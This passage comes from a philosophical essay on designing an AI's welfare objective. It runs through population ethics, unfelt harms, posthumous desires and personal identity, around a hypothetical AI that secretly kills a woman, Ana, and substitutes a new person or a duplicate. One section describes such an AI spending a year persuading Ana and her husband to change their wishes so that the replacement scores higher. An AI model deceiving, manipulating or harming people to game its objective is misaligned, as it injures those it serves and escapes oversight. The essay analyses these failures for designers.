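The designers need to define harm carefully. *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* (Chappell 2022) describes a child who will die now unless someone saves her. If saved, she will live for 20 years and then die of an illness that deprives her of another 50. Dying now would deprive her of only the 20 years, so an agent who simply tried to minimise the harm of deaths would let her die. Arrhenius's definition avoids this mistake because it compares how her whole life goes under the available options. Nobody can give her the last 50 years, so saving her does her no harm.

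Comparing outcomes only in pairs can also go wrong. Suppose there are three possible people and two of them exist in each outcome.

| Outcome | Xavier | Yasmin | Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | Does not exist |
| B | Does not exist | 10 | 5 |
| C | 5 | Does not exist | 10 |

B beats A because Yasmin is worse off in A, C beats B because Zoe is worse off in B, and A beats C because Xavier is worse off in C. An AI with this ranking could always find a reason to move to the next outcome. Arrhenius solves the problem by measuring each person's harm against the best that person could have had in any of the three outcomes. Each outcome then has a total of 15 and a harm of 5, so they all rank equally.

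The rule's more serious weakness is that, for any finite weight, enough new people can outweigh the harm to the person replaced. If *w* = 1, replacing Ana with two new people gives a total of 920, minus 280 for the harm to her. The resulting 640 is more than the 560 for not replacing her. In general, replacement scores higher when it adds more than 0.875 × (1 + *w*) new people with 320 points each. That means at least 10 people when *w* is 10, and 89 when it is 100.

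Arrhenius gives a larger example in which existing people lose most of what makes their lives good. Ten people could each have a life worth 10, for a total of 100, or a life worth 1 alongside 200 new people whose lives are also worth 1, for a total of 210. The second option harms the original ten by 90, and subtracting that harm with a weight of 1 leaves 120. Since 120 is more than 100, the rule ranks 210 short, barely worthwhile lives above ten long, excellent ones.

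Giving harm absolute priority would prevent this, but it would also have absurd implications. Suppose a policy would cause one existing person an extra pinprick on her fifth birthday. It would also ensure that the billions of people born later have excellent lives, whereas without it billions of *different* people would have lives barely worth living. None of the later people exist in both outcomes, so the pinprick is the only comparative harm, and the policy would be wrong under this rule. Arrhenius concludes that Comparativism faces a dilemma, because giving harm a lot of weight leads to results like this one, while giving it little weight provides little support for preserving lives.

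Intermediate weights may still be reasonable. Chappell favours a hybrid view on which we have an impersonal reason to want good lives to exist and an additional reason to care about particular people who exist or will exist anyway. A reader of his essay suggested expressing this as a number *C*, the value of creating a life as a fraction of the value of saving one. *C* is 1 under the total rule and 0 if we have no reason to create anyone. Chappell replied that he would be most comfortable with about 0.5 but could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

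In Ana's case, this is another form of the comparative-harm rule, with *C* = 1/(1 + *w*). A single new person outweighs her only if *C* is above 0.875, which is higher than any value in Chappell's range. It takes two new people to outweigh her if *C* is 0.5, and five if it is 0.2. Chappell was mainly discussing whom to help, and he thinks that our reasons against killing are especially strong. An objective that contained only *C* would leave out those reasons.

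He also suggests that death may be bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans, and not only because it takes away good years. If thwarting Ana's plans counted for more than 40 points, it would outweigh the new person's advantage. But Chappell argues that this extra badness can't be very large, because a happy child who died painlessly would then have been better off never existing, which he finds hard to believe.

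Not everyone thinks Ana's case needs an extra reason. Vasco Grilo, another reader of the essay, compared a world in which 100 people live happily for 100 years with one in which 100 people live for 50 years and 100 new people then replace them for another 50. The two seemed morally identical to him. Chappell answered that we should imagine ourselves inside the world in its 49th year, deciding whether to save the people around us or let others replace them. This change of viewpoint changes many people's judgement, but a defender of the total rule can say that it only makes us partial to those we have already met.

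### Counting only those who exist either way

The last rule in the table is the narrow individual-affecting view, which Singer calls the prior-existence view. It doesn't count the new person's 320 points, so no number of new people could make up for Ana's loss. It is the only rule in the table that gives this result without depending on a weight, a critical level or the quality of other people's lives.

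However, the rule can fail over a series of decisions. Suppose the AI creates the new person while there is enough for both women. Nobody is worse off, so the rule allows it. Ten years later resources run short, and the AI can support only one of them. Both now exist whatever it does, so if the new person's remaining years would be better than Ana's, the rule favours letting Ana die. An AI that compared complete plans at the start would see that Ana loses 30 years under this one, but an AI that applied the rule afresh to each decision would create the new person and later let Ana die.

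The better-known objection concerns people with terrible lives. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, describes a country choosing an energy policy. The policy would make the country's present inhabitants slightly better off, but its waste would make life miserable for people in the distant future. Without the policy, different people would live then and have very good lives. If we ignore everyone whose existence depends on the choice, the policy counts as better because it slightly benefits present people. In the same way, an AI under this rule could create someone who suffers at −8 a year for 40 years to raise Carl's lifetime welfare by one point.

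An obvious repair is to count the misery of new people but not their happiness. Most of us already think something like this about having children, but it is difficult to justify. Arrhenius points out that the usual argument against saying existence is better for someone works equally well against saying it is worse. McMahan, in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, finds that the difference between harming and benefiting supports only a weaker asymmetry, on which we still have some reason to create good lives.

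Giving no weight to the happiness of new people also has unwelcome results. In some future world, almost everyone might have an excellent life, while a few people have a rare disease that makes theirs not worth living. If only the bad lives count, it would be better for nobody to exist in that world.

Some recent defences try to avoid this by distinguishing reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only justify it. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that the happiness in a new life gives us permission to create it but can never require us to. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* draws a similar distinction. On such a view, parents have no duty to have a happy child, but a child's happiness can make it acceptable to have that child even though they will suffer at times.

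Whether this protects Ana depends on what else the new person's happiness can justify, and Thornley sorts recent individual-affecting views partly by their answer. On *hard* views, happy new lives can make up for bad new lives but never for harm to someone who exists anyway, so the AI must not replace Ana. On *soft* views, a good enough new life can also make it permissible to harm existing people. Thornley classes Pummer's view as soft, along with those of Abelard Podgorski, Joe Horton and Andreas Mogensen. Such a view would never require the AI to replace Ana, but it might allow it. If the AI also had a reason to save money, that permission might be enough for it to replace her.

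Ralf Bader's version offers her even less. He holds that we can compare populations of the same size by adding up their welfare, but that populations of different sizes are incomparable, so one life of 560 could not be ranked against two lives totalling 600. But if the AI were going to create someone in any case, both outcomes would contain two people, and the outcome with 841 points would rank above the one with 840.

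A hard view that counts the misery of new people fits most judgements about Ana and avoids the worst results of the prior-existence rule. Its drawback shows in an example Thornley cites, in which everyone alive has a wonderful life but there will be no future generations unless one person scratches a finger. Considering welfare alone, a hard view forbids the scratch, however many wonderful lives would follow. Designers who cared about humanity's survival would have to give it value in some other way.

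Thornley's own objection is about who counts as a new person. Suppose surgeons can divide a woman's brain and put each half into a copy of her body, and both people wake up with her memories and character. If they leave her whole, her life will be worth 80 points. If they divide her, she will have 70 points before the operation, and each of the two people afterwards will have 100. Dividing her seems good for her, since each of the two has everything that could matter in her survival. But if they count as new people, a hard view forbids the operation because she gets only 70 points instead of 80.

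If the people produced by division do not count as new, their welfare has full weight. An individual-affecting view that adds up welfare could then require surgeons to keep dividing everyone until the world was full of people whose lives were barely worth living. This closely resembles the result that led many philosophers to reject the total rule. Thornley concludes that we have little reason to prefer individual-affecting views.

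This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete theory, but it does not help the AI justify replacing Ana with the new person. The new person has none of Ana's psychology, and there is no plausible sense in which Ana survives as her. If the replacement were instead an exact duplicate, with all of Ana's psychology, an AI that counted only existing people would first have to decide whether the duplicate was one of them.

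## Harms that are never felt, including harms after death

Replacing Ana may harm her husband, Carl, as well as Ana herself. He goes on living with a woman who is not his wife. He would be horrified to find out, but he never does, so his feelings, his survey answers and his rating of the marriage all stay the same. Philosophers disagree about whether Carl has lost anyone if the substitute is an exact duplicate, so we can leave that case aside for now. If the substitute is the new person or the empty imitation, he has lost his wife, and the question is whether a loss he never feels is bad for him.

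### What Carl loses without noticing

Nagel's 1970 essay on death discusses a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and are polite to his face. Nagel rejects the view that only suffering can harm us, which implies that nothing bad has happened to the man as long as he doesn't find out. He thinks we are upset to discover a betrayal because we think it was already bad for us. If the upset were the only harm, we should blame whoever told us about the betrayal more than the people who committed it.

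An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death describes a case of Nozick's that is closer to Carl's. An enemy tells an elaborate lie that makes your partner hate you but go on pretending to love you, to keep watch on you for the rest of your life. You lose your partner's love but keep every appearance of it. Carl is in much the same position with the imitation, which feels nothing for him. The new person, however, might come to love him, and then he would lack only Ana herself.

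*David Boonin* (Timmerman, 2022) reviews Boonin's book *Dead Wrong*, which argues that people can suffer harm they never feel. In Boonin's example, Carol promises Bob she will be faithful but secretly cheats on him, and his experiences stay exactly as they would have been if she hadn't. Boonin compares Bob with Rob, whose life is the same except that nobody cheats on him. If you would rather a baby have Rob's life than Bob's, you seem to think that Carol has made Bob's life worse.

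Hedonists have a reply to such comparisons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses a similar pair of lives from Shelly Kagan, in which one businessman is loved and respected and another only believes that he is. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people who compare lives like these let morality influence their judgement of wellbeing, since only the man who really achieves things does some good in the world.

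This explanation fits the imitation better than the new person. Carl's kindness benefits nobody when he brings the imitation breakfast in bed, but when he does the same for the new person, he makes a real woman happy, just as he did with Ana. Anyone who still thinks his life is worse with the new person must have another reason.

### Experiments with the experience machine

Philosophers have long used Nozick's experience machine to show that people care about more than how their lives feel. One survey of the literature found 28 scholars who said it refutes hedonism or similar theories. Since 2010, researchers have tested whether ordinary people respond as Nozick expected, and whether they do so for his reasons.

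Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students, and 84% preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. In his version, a stranger tells you that you have spent your whole life in a machine because someone connected you by mistake, and offers to unplug you. If people valued reality above all, most of them should want to leave. *The Chronicle of Higher Education* reports that 54% chose to leave when they were told nothing about their real life, 50% when told they would be a millionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% when told they would be in a maximum security prison. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or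 not it is real. He still defends this explanation in the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

These results are weaker than they look. Each version had only 24 participants, so the 13% was three people. Basil Smith pointed out that leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know. Boonin objects that the surveys favour staying because they say the machine's operators will wipe the memories of anyone who leaves. But in De Brigard's text, as McConnell Center (2022) quotes it, the operators erase only the memory of the conversation, and only for people who stay. That still makes staying more attractive, because people who stay don't have to live with knowing the truth.

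Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. When asked which would be best for Boris from now on, 55% of respondents chose the machine. However, Boris had enjoyed himself much more inside it, so respondents could have valued reality and still thought the extra pleasure mattered more. Rowland (2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Of 81 people, 73 chose real life, and seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

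| Choice offered | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a machine that gives any experience you want (Weijers, 2013) | 79 | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown life (De Brigard) | 24 | 54% |
| Leave the machine for prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 13% |
| Real life or a more enjoyable machine, for Boris (Weijers, 2013) | About 80 | 45% |
| Real life or an equally enjoyable machine, for Boris (Rowland) | 81 | 90% |
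| Enter a more enjoyable machine (Weijers, 2018) | 140 | 58% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered their own (Weijers, 2018) | 101 | 32% |

Rowland's version is the most relevant to Carl, whose life feels as good with a substitute as it did with Ana. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the study because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that even a slight preference for reality decides the choice when everything else is equal. The result therefore suggests that most people give real contact some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

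The last two rows of the table come from *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018). In both versions, each machine serves one person, who meets only simulated people. The share of participants choosing reality fell from 58% to 32% in the version where their families and friends had already entered their own machines and could no longer be reached. Much of what people value about reality seems to be the other people in it. This suggests that many people in Carl's position would refuse a simulated spouse while the real one was still available, but that many might choose a convincing substitute over living alone once Ana was dead. Even so, the AI killed her and gave Carl no choice.

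A study by Hindriks and Douven (2018) fits this reading. When they offered people a pill instead of a machine, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. According to the encyclopedia, such a pill would change people's feelings but leave them in touch with the world around them.

None of these surveys had participants directly rate how well a deceived person's life is going. Kneer and Haybron (2024) did this in *Happiness and well-being*, with a story about a cheerful man who does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after they learned about the deception. Their ratings depended far more on how he felt than on his real circumstances, although the deception mattered more when they rated whether he had a "good life" than when they rated whether he was "happy". Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, found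 something similar with stories about a painter called Richard. Participants thought that happiness, success and getting what he wanted each made his life go better, but happiness had an especially strong effect.

Designers can reasonably start from the popular opinion that Carl is still doing fairly well but has lost something, though that opinion doesn't settle what is good for him. Suppose that being married to the real Ana is worth 0.75 points a year to him, on top of how the marriage feels, and that he has 40 years left. He then loses 30 points, and the new person's advantage over Ana shrinks from 40 points to 10. If the real marriage is worth more than one point a year, the replacement scores lower than leaving Ana alone. Carl exists either way, so even a narrow individual-affecting view counts his loss. But this protects Ana only because she has a husband, so it would not protect a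 hermit.

### Ana's wishes after her death

Most of us also have wishes about what will happen after we die. Clyfford Still, an American painter, spent his career trying to ensure that all his work would either be kept together in a single museum or not be seen at all. The museum opened about 30 years after his death. Boonin thinks this was good for Still, and that selling his roughly 2,400 works around the world would have harmed him.

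Aristotle reported a popular belief that the dead can have good and bad fortune, much as a living person can without noticing. George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg gave this belief a modern basis in desire theories of wellbeing. Feinberg distinguishes fulfilling a desire, which requires only that the desired thing happens, from the satisfaction we feel when we believe it has happened. A desire can therefore be fulfilled or thwarted after the person who had it has died, even though they can no longer feel satisfied.

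Suppose Ana and Carl have a six-year-old daughter. Ana wants to raise the girl, wants the girl to have a happy childhood, and wants her family to mourn her when she dies. Secretly replacing Ana would affect each of these wishes differently.

The killing alone defeats Ana's wish to raise her daughter. Her wish for the girl to have a happy childhood may still come true, since the new person could be an excellent mother. Her wish to be mourned would have come true if the AI had only killed her, because Carl and the girl would have grieved. Instead, they see a woman who looks like her at breakfast and don't grieve. On this account, the substitution harms Ana a second time, even though it improves all the scores that depend on her family's feelings.

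That result depends on what Ana wants. Some people would rather spare their families the grief, and on a desire theory, secrecy would benefit them. The account also needs a limit on which desires count. In Parfit's example, you meet a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, hope that she recovers, and then forget her. If she recovers years later, it seems odd to say that this makes your life better. Boonin therefore holds that an act harms someone if they want something relevant to their life to be true and the act makes it false. Ana's child and her place in her family's memory are clearly relevant to her life, though it is hard to say in general where relevance ends.

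### Can anything harm Ana once she is dead?

Ernest Partridge objected that once a person is dead, nothing can alter any moment of her life. If nobody mourns Ana a year after her death, that seems too late to harm her, unless causes can work backwards in time. Partridge thought we can wrong the dead but not harm them. James Stacey Taylor, who calls his position "full-blooded Epicureanism", denies that we can do either.

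Pitcher answers that a later event can make something true of Ana without changing her. If she predicts on Monday that it will rain on Friday, Friday's weather determines whether she was right, but it doesn't alter her brain on Monday. In the same way, if nobody ever mourns her, it was already true when she was 39 that one of her wishes would fail. Pitcher dates this harm, like the harm of death itself, to the years when she has the wish. Franchitti, writing in a student philosophy journal, quotes Pitcher's claim that his critics wrongly treat harm as "a kind of alteration in one's metaphysical state".

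Boonin adds that if Carol cheats on Bob while he is in another city, she harms him immediately, even though no physical cause can cross that distance in an instant. Anyone who accepts this already accepts that harm doesn't require a physical effect to reach the victim. Timmerman finds the comparison impeccable but suggests that it might count against desire theories instead, because perhaps we should doubt a theory that implies harm is exempt from the ordinary limits on causes.

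Partridge also argued that an event can thwart a desire only while someone still has it. By the time Carl fails to mourn, Ana no longer wants anything. Mark Vorobej and David Suits develop this by asking why anyone should care whether their desires come true after they have stopped having them. Parfit replies that only some desires are conditional on our continuing to have them. If you want to go swimming this afternoon but no longer feel like it by lunchtime, you lose nothing by staying at home. But Ana wants her daughter to be happy even after Ana herself no longer has that desire.

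Steven Luper has a different reply, which works even if we have no reason to fulfil desires we have lost interest in. If the harm falls while Ana is alive, it falls when she still wants to be mourned, so it doesn't matter that she later has no desires.

Velleman's objection is harder to answer. He rejects the idea that Ana was already worse off at 39. His reason is that we think of how well someone is doing now as "a fact intrinsic to the present". If a friend had asked during the last year of Ana's life how she was, "very well" would have been the natural answer, even from someone who knew what the AI would do. But the objection concerns welfare at a particular time, and Velleman lets later events affect the value of a whole life. An objective that scores lifetime welfare could therefore subtract points for Ana's unfulfilled wish without assigning the loss to a particular year.

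Barbara Levenbook and Feinberg tried to show that people who believe death is a harm cannot consistently reject harm after death. If death is the first moment at which someone no longer exists, then the harm of death comes after its victim has gone. Anyone who rejects later harms because the victim no longer exists must also deny that being killed is a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can avoid this conclusion by holding that a person still exists at the moment she dies. Levenbook's later *Welfare and Harm After Death* argues separately that events outside a person's existence can affect her welfare.

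Timmerman thinks Boonin's argument will persuade mainly people who already favour desire theories or share his reaction to Carol's affair. That seems right, and a hedonist can reject the argument at the first step, since neither Bob nor Carl feels anything. But designers who count Carl's loss because he doesn't get what he wants will find it hard to ignore Ana's wishes, since the same act defeats the wishes of both and neither notices anything. Someone could also argue the reverse, that Ana is beyond harm and so Carl has lost nothing either, but fewer people will believe that.

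### Three conditions on an objective that counts desires

An AI's designers might try to protect Ana by making the objective count fulfilled desires. Whether this works depends on which desires it counts, how long it counts them, and how it measures whether they have come true.

Suppose the objective starts with the total of how good everyone feels, which is 560 if Ana lives and 600 if the new person replaces her. It then subtracts points for wishes that go unfulfilled:

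score = total felt welfare − Σⱼ wⱼuⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of wish j, and uⱼ is 1 if the wish goes unfulfilled and 0 if it comes true. In this example, Ana's wish to raise her daughter has weight 30, her wish to be mourned has weight 10, and Carl's wish to live with Ana has weight 30. We assume all three come true if the AI leaves Ana alone.

| Wishes the objective counts | Ana: raise her daughter | Ana: be mourned | Carl: live with Ana | Score if replaced |
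|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes about the world, kept after death and checked against the facts | −30 | −10 | −30 | 530 |
| Only wishes about one's own feelings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Only wishes of people who are still alive | 0 | 0 | −30 | 570 |
| Only wishes that appear to have failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Only the objective in the first row scores the replacement below 560. Each of the others leaves out one condition, and the AI then prefers to replace Ana.

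*The wishes have to be about the world.* A designer might ask people whether they feel that they are getting what they want out of life, and Carl would say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people's desires concern only their own mental states, a desire theory gives the same results as a theory that counts only mental states. The objective would then still score only mental states. The condition also fails for anyone who really cares only about feelings. If Carl sincerely wanted only to feel married, a desire theory would imply that he had lost nothing.

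*The objective has to keep counting people's wishes after they die.* If it drops them, Ana's death removes a possible loss of 40 points, and only Carl's wish still counts against the replacement. The AI could score higher by replacing Carl on the same night, so that his wish disappears too. It would even have a reason to kill people whose wishes can't come true, because each of them lowers the score for as long as they live.

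An objective that added points for fulfilled wishes would avoid that last problem. It would also count the fact that Ana no longer raises her daughter, which she can do only if she lives. But if it ignored the wishes of the dead, it would give no points for her being mourned in either outcome, so it would still leave out the harm that the substitution does to her.

*The objective has to depend on whether the wishes really come true.* Suppose the new person dies at 80, still under Ana's name. Carl and the daughter weep at the funeral, and an AI checking Ana's list of wishes finds evidence that her family has mourned her. They may be grieving partly for the real Ana, since some of their memories are from before the replacement. But they don't know that she died 40 years ago, and she would hardly have accepted this as the mourning she wished for. The evidence for her other two wishes looks even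 better, because the records show a devoted mother and a long marriage.

An objective that meets all three conditions still gives Ana's and Carl's wishes only some weight. If the AI can create two new people with the resources Ana would have used, the felt total rises to 920, and subtracting 70 leaves 850. Adding Ana's desire to go on living, which Singer relied on, would only raise the number of new people needed for replacing her to score higher.

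The account also leaves out people who haven't yet formed the relevant desires. A newborn has no wishes about its adult life, and if it dies, it never will. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Pitcher's view implies that dying would not harm someone in this way if they had never cared about what they would miss, even though living on might be in their interest. If the AI secretly replaced a baby, it would defeat the parents' wishes but none of the baby's own.

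### If the AI changes the desires first

The three conditions assume that people's wishes stay fixed while the AI decides what to do. An AI that talks to Ana and Carl every day could spend a year changing their minds. It might persuade Ana that other people could raise her daughter just as well, and that there is no point in being mourned. It might persuade Carl that all he wants is a kind companion. The replacement would then defeat none of their wishes, and the score would be 600 again.

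None of the three conditions prevents this. Carl's new wish is about the world, and it really comes true because the new person is kind. Ana's last wishes still count towards the score after her death, but they no longer include anything the replacement would prevent. An objective that penalises unfulfilled wishes rewards this kind of persuasion even when the AI has no plans to kill anyone, because people who want less are easier to satisfy.

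One remedy is to keep counting the wishes people had before they changed their minds. Boonin partly supports this. He thinks fulfilling a desire can improve a person's life even after they have stopped having it, provided the desire was not conditional on their still having it. Ana's earlier wish for her family to mourn her could be of this kind. If so, talking her out of it would not remove the harm from her lifetime welfare. But Boonin also allows that we might have reason to prioritize how well a person's life goes from now on. An AI that considered only the future would ignore Ana's earlier wish.

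Counting every past wish would cause problems in ordinary life. Suppose that at 20 Ana wanted above all to be a concert pianist, whatever she might come to think later, and that at 25 she happily gave up that ambition to become a vet. If her old wish kept its full weight, the AI would have a reason to steer her back to the piano against her will. Parfit thought we have no self-interested reason to fulfil past desires that we no longer care about, and he seems right in a case like this.

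The two cases differ in how Ana came to change her mind. She gave up the piano for her own reasons, whereas the AI talked her out of her attachment to her family so that replacing her would score better. An objective could use a record of people's wishes from before the AI began talking to them, but the record would gradually go out of date, and within ten years Ana might hardly recognise herself in it. It could instead disregard any change the AI caused, but that would be too strict, because it would rule out changes that came from good advice or from a book the AI recommended. The designers would need a standard for which kinds of influence are legitimate, and they could not get one by asking Ana and Carl what they want after the AI has influenced their answers.

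## Exact duplicates and the value of a particular person

An AI that replaces Ana with an exact duplicate doesn't need to change anyone's wishes first. The duplicate wakes up wanting to raise Ana's daughter, and she does. Carl wants to live with Ana, and he goes on living with someone who has her memories, character and plans. Suppose the objective adds up everyone's feelings and subtracts 70 points if the AI defeats the family's wishes. If the duplicate is Ana, the AI has defeated no one's wishes and the outcome scores 560, the same as if it had left her alone, but the score drops to 490 if the duplicate is somebody else. The AI's choice therefore depends on whether Ana has died, and philosophers disagree about that.

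### Parfit on what matters in survival

Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy at the destination. The copy remembers the traveller's childhood and continues the traveller's plans. Parfit thought this would be "about as good as ordinary survival". According to *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025), he wrote "about" only because people may be sentimental about their old bodies, as they are about old shoes, and he later dropped the word.

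Parfit's reason is the idea behind McMahan's account of death, that what matters is how closely a future person is tied to us psychologically. Parfit called this psychological continuity "relation R" and thought any cause could produce it. A living brain normally produces it, but on his view a copying machine would work just as well.

Parfit's main argument uses the kind of brain division in Thornley's example. If surgeons moved half of Ana's brain into a new body and the other half died, most people would agree that she had survived. Now suppose the surgeons successfully move each half into a different body. Ana can't be both of the resulting people, because she is one person, and she has no better claim to be one than the other. Strictly speaking, she no longer exists. But her relation to each of them is just what it would have been if the other half had died, so the second success can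 hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that we shouldn't care whether some future person will be identical to us, as long as relation R holds.

Some people accept this easily. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggests in *What counts as death?* that he stops existing at every moment and a new person replaces him. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, because they will continue his relationships and projects. If someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. On that view, Ana's death would be bad if nobody replaced her, because her projects would end, but the duplicate continues them.

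Relation R comes in degrees, which creates a problem if an AI can choose how closely to copy someone. Karpus and Strasser imagine a faulty teleporter that changes a traveller's favourite ice cream, makes a pianist lose her skill, or turns an astrophysicist into someone who believes the Earth is flat. Parfit thought that whether the traveller has survived is an empty question in the middle of such a range. Let *s* be the strength of Ana's tie to her substitute, as a fraction of the tie she would have had to her own future, so that *s* is 1 for an exact duplicate and 0 for the new person. If the substitute's years score 8 points each, they are worth *s* × 320 points to Ana. A cheerful near-copy with *s* = 0.9 therefore gives her 288 points of what matters, 8 more than if she had lived.

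By this reasoning, whenever *s* is above 0.875, the AI benefits Ana by killing her and replacing her with a slightly happier version. A follower of Parfit can answer that therapy and education also change people, and we don't usually call that a loss. Unlike with therapy, though, Ana has no chance to refuse the secret replacement.

### If Ana is an animal or a particular mind

On physical views of identity, a person lasts as long as a certain body, brain or organism does. Eric Olson thinks we are human animals. There is an animal in Ana's bed and it seems to think, so if Ana were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the bed. An animal can't move into a new body by having its features copied, so on this view Ana dies when her original body does.

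This view has trouble with brain transplants. If surgeons put Ana's brain in another woman's body, most of us think Ana goes with it, but Olson has to say that she stays behind without a brain. McMahan avoids this result by holding that we are embodied minds, and that each of us survives as long as enough of the same brain remains capable of consciousness. Peter Unger also thinks survival depends on a brain that keeps supporting our basic mental capacities. He argues against Parfit that we value the lives of particular people in a way that doesn't transfer to copies.

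Both can accept much of what Parfit says about division, because in that case half of Ana's living brain carries on in each body. The case may show that what matters can survive without identity, but Parfit needs a further argument to show that a copy made from scanned data, with none of her brain in it, preserves what matters.

Changing the timing makes the step look less safe. Suppose the AI builds the duplicate an hour early, and Ana wakes up and meets her. It would be strange to tell Ana that she is about to survive as the woman across the room. *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* (Campbell, Liu and Nyholm, 2025) makes a similar point about digital copies. A copy that exists alongside a person can't be that person, and it would be mysterious if the copy became her when she died, since nothing about it would have changed. Parfit would accept that the woman across the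 room isn't Ana, but say this doesn't matter, since Ana would lose only an hour of memories.

Losing more than an hour makes that harder to accept. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who dies in a parachuting accident, returns from a five-month-old backup, and has to retake her knitting course. Restoring a backup from when she was five years old would be much more like death, so the essay suggests that death may be a matter of degree for such beings. If the AI copied Ana from a seven-year-old scan, the copy wouldn't know Ana's six-year-old daughter.

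| What matters for Ana's future | Does the duplicate preserve it? | Ana's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity with any cause (Parfit) | Yes | 0 |
| The same living animal (Olson) | No | 280 |
| The same mind in the same brain (McMahan, Unger) | No | 280 |

Several rules for comparing populations also depend on whether Ana's 40 years and the duplicate's 40 years count as one life of 560 points or two lives of 280. If they count as two, the average per life halves, a critical-level rule subtracts its fixed amount twice instead of once, and a rule that counts only people who exist whether or not the replacement happens scores it at 280 instead of 560. Total welfare is 560 in both cases, so designers who use a plain total can't protect Ana from a duplicate by refuting Parfit.

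Designers who count harm to individuals could allow for doubt about Parfit's view, as Burkhardt does for Epicurus's. If they are 90% confident in Parfit's view, Ana's expected loss is again 28 points. If the duplicate saves resources worth 20 points, the AI would not replace Ana, but it would if the designers' confidence rose above about 93%.

They should be wary of being that confident. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) compares personal identity to fatherhood. Before anyone understood genetics, people might reasonably have thought that a child's father was the man who accepted the role. Scientists then discovered a further fact, genetic parentage, that many parents and children care about. A future theory of consciousness might similarly reveal something about identity that no one can now describe, but by then it would be too late to help Ana.

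Kent also asks whether living the same life many times over is worth more than living it once. Copying one scanned brain would probably take fewer resources than scanning many different ones. An AI with a state score would therefore have a reason to fill its computers with copies of one very contented person, provided the copies felt anything. Parfit's view doesn't settle whether this would be a good result, because it is about what matters in one person's survival, not how many people there should be.

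### What Carl loves

Carl's loss is a separate problem, because he might have a reason to want the original Ana even if a duplicate were as good as survival for her.

Few people think we love someone only for their qualities. If Carl loved Ana that way, he should be equally happy with anyone who shared her qualities, and happier with someone who had more of them. Robert Nozick observed that we may start to love someone because of their characteristics, but that we then love the person, and our love doesn't transfer to someone who "scores" higher. The new person is someone who scores higher. The duplicate is a harder test because she has every quality Ana had, including her fondness for Carl.

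Parfit imagined falling in love with a woman called Mary Smith, who then uses a machine to replace herself with a replica (Grau and Pury 2013, *Attitudes Towards Reference and Replaceability*). He claimed that he would and should love the replica, and that anyone who didn't would have a bad reason. The example is set in an imaginary community where people routinely replace themselves this way, but Grau and Pury think Parfit's general view commits him to the same conclusion about our world.

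Philosophers who reject that conclusion explain Ana's importance to Carl in different ways. David Velleman thinks love is a response to a person's value as a rational being. Following Kant, he holds that things with a price have equivalents, while persons have dignity and no equivalent. This explains why it is wrong to trade Ana for someone more cheerful. But the duplicate has the same dignity as Ana, so Velleman still has to explain why Carl should mind having the duplicate instead.

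Niko Kolodny answers that love is a way of valuing a relationship, including its shared history. Ana met Carl, married him and had a child with him, while the duplicate only seems to remember doing so. Grau likewise argues in *Love and History* that we can't understand how love depends on the past without appreciating that the person we love is irreplaceable.

If Kolodny is right, Carl's reasons for loving Ana don't apply to the duplicate on her first morning. *The Duplication of Love's Reasons* argues that someone could come to have reasons to love a duplicate, but that they would be different reasons and would take time to develop. After 20 years of marriage, Carl and the duplicate would have a real history, even though it began with a killing. Suppose the difference between Ana and the duplicate is worth 0.75 points to Carl in the first year and shrinks steadily to nothing over 20 years.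 His total loss is then about 7.5 points. An AI that saved resources worth 20 points by using the duplicate would still achieve a higher total score, so Carl's love gives Ana little protection if the objective merely counts it as one of his benefits.

Campbell and colleagues use the film *Swan Song* (2021) to ask whether a relationship continues when one person in it is replaced. Cameron, who is dying, agrees to let a clone with his memories take his place. His wife Poppy doesn't know about the illness or the clone. The paper changes the ending so that doctors cure Cameron and he lives on far from his family, which makes it hard to deny that he and the clone are two people. Poppy's life with the clone is then a new relationship that seems to her like the old one. Similarly, if someone secretly exchanges a mother's newborn for its identical twin, her relationship with the first baby doesn't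 continue with the second.

The comparison is less conclusive for Carl because Ana is dead, so no survivor elsewhere has a better claim to be his wife. Someone who thinks the duplicate is Ana will say the marriage has continued. But if she isn't Ana, his marriage has ended, even though he and the duplicate get on just as well.

### A wife or Ana

Robert Kraut compared love to the way proper names work. A general term such as "stapler" applies to anything that fits the description, while a name stays attached to one individual. On Saul Kripke's theory, a chain of use connects the name to that individual, whatever descriptions people associate with it. If you built a perfect copy of Kripke, "Saul Kripke" would still refer to the original.

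A relationship score can rate either Carl's relationship with whoever fills the role of his wife or his relationship with Ana in particular.

| Over the next 40 years | Ana lives | Exact duplicate takes over |
|---|---|---|
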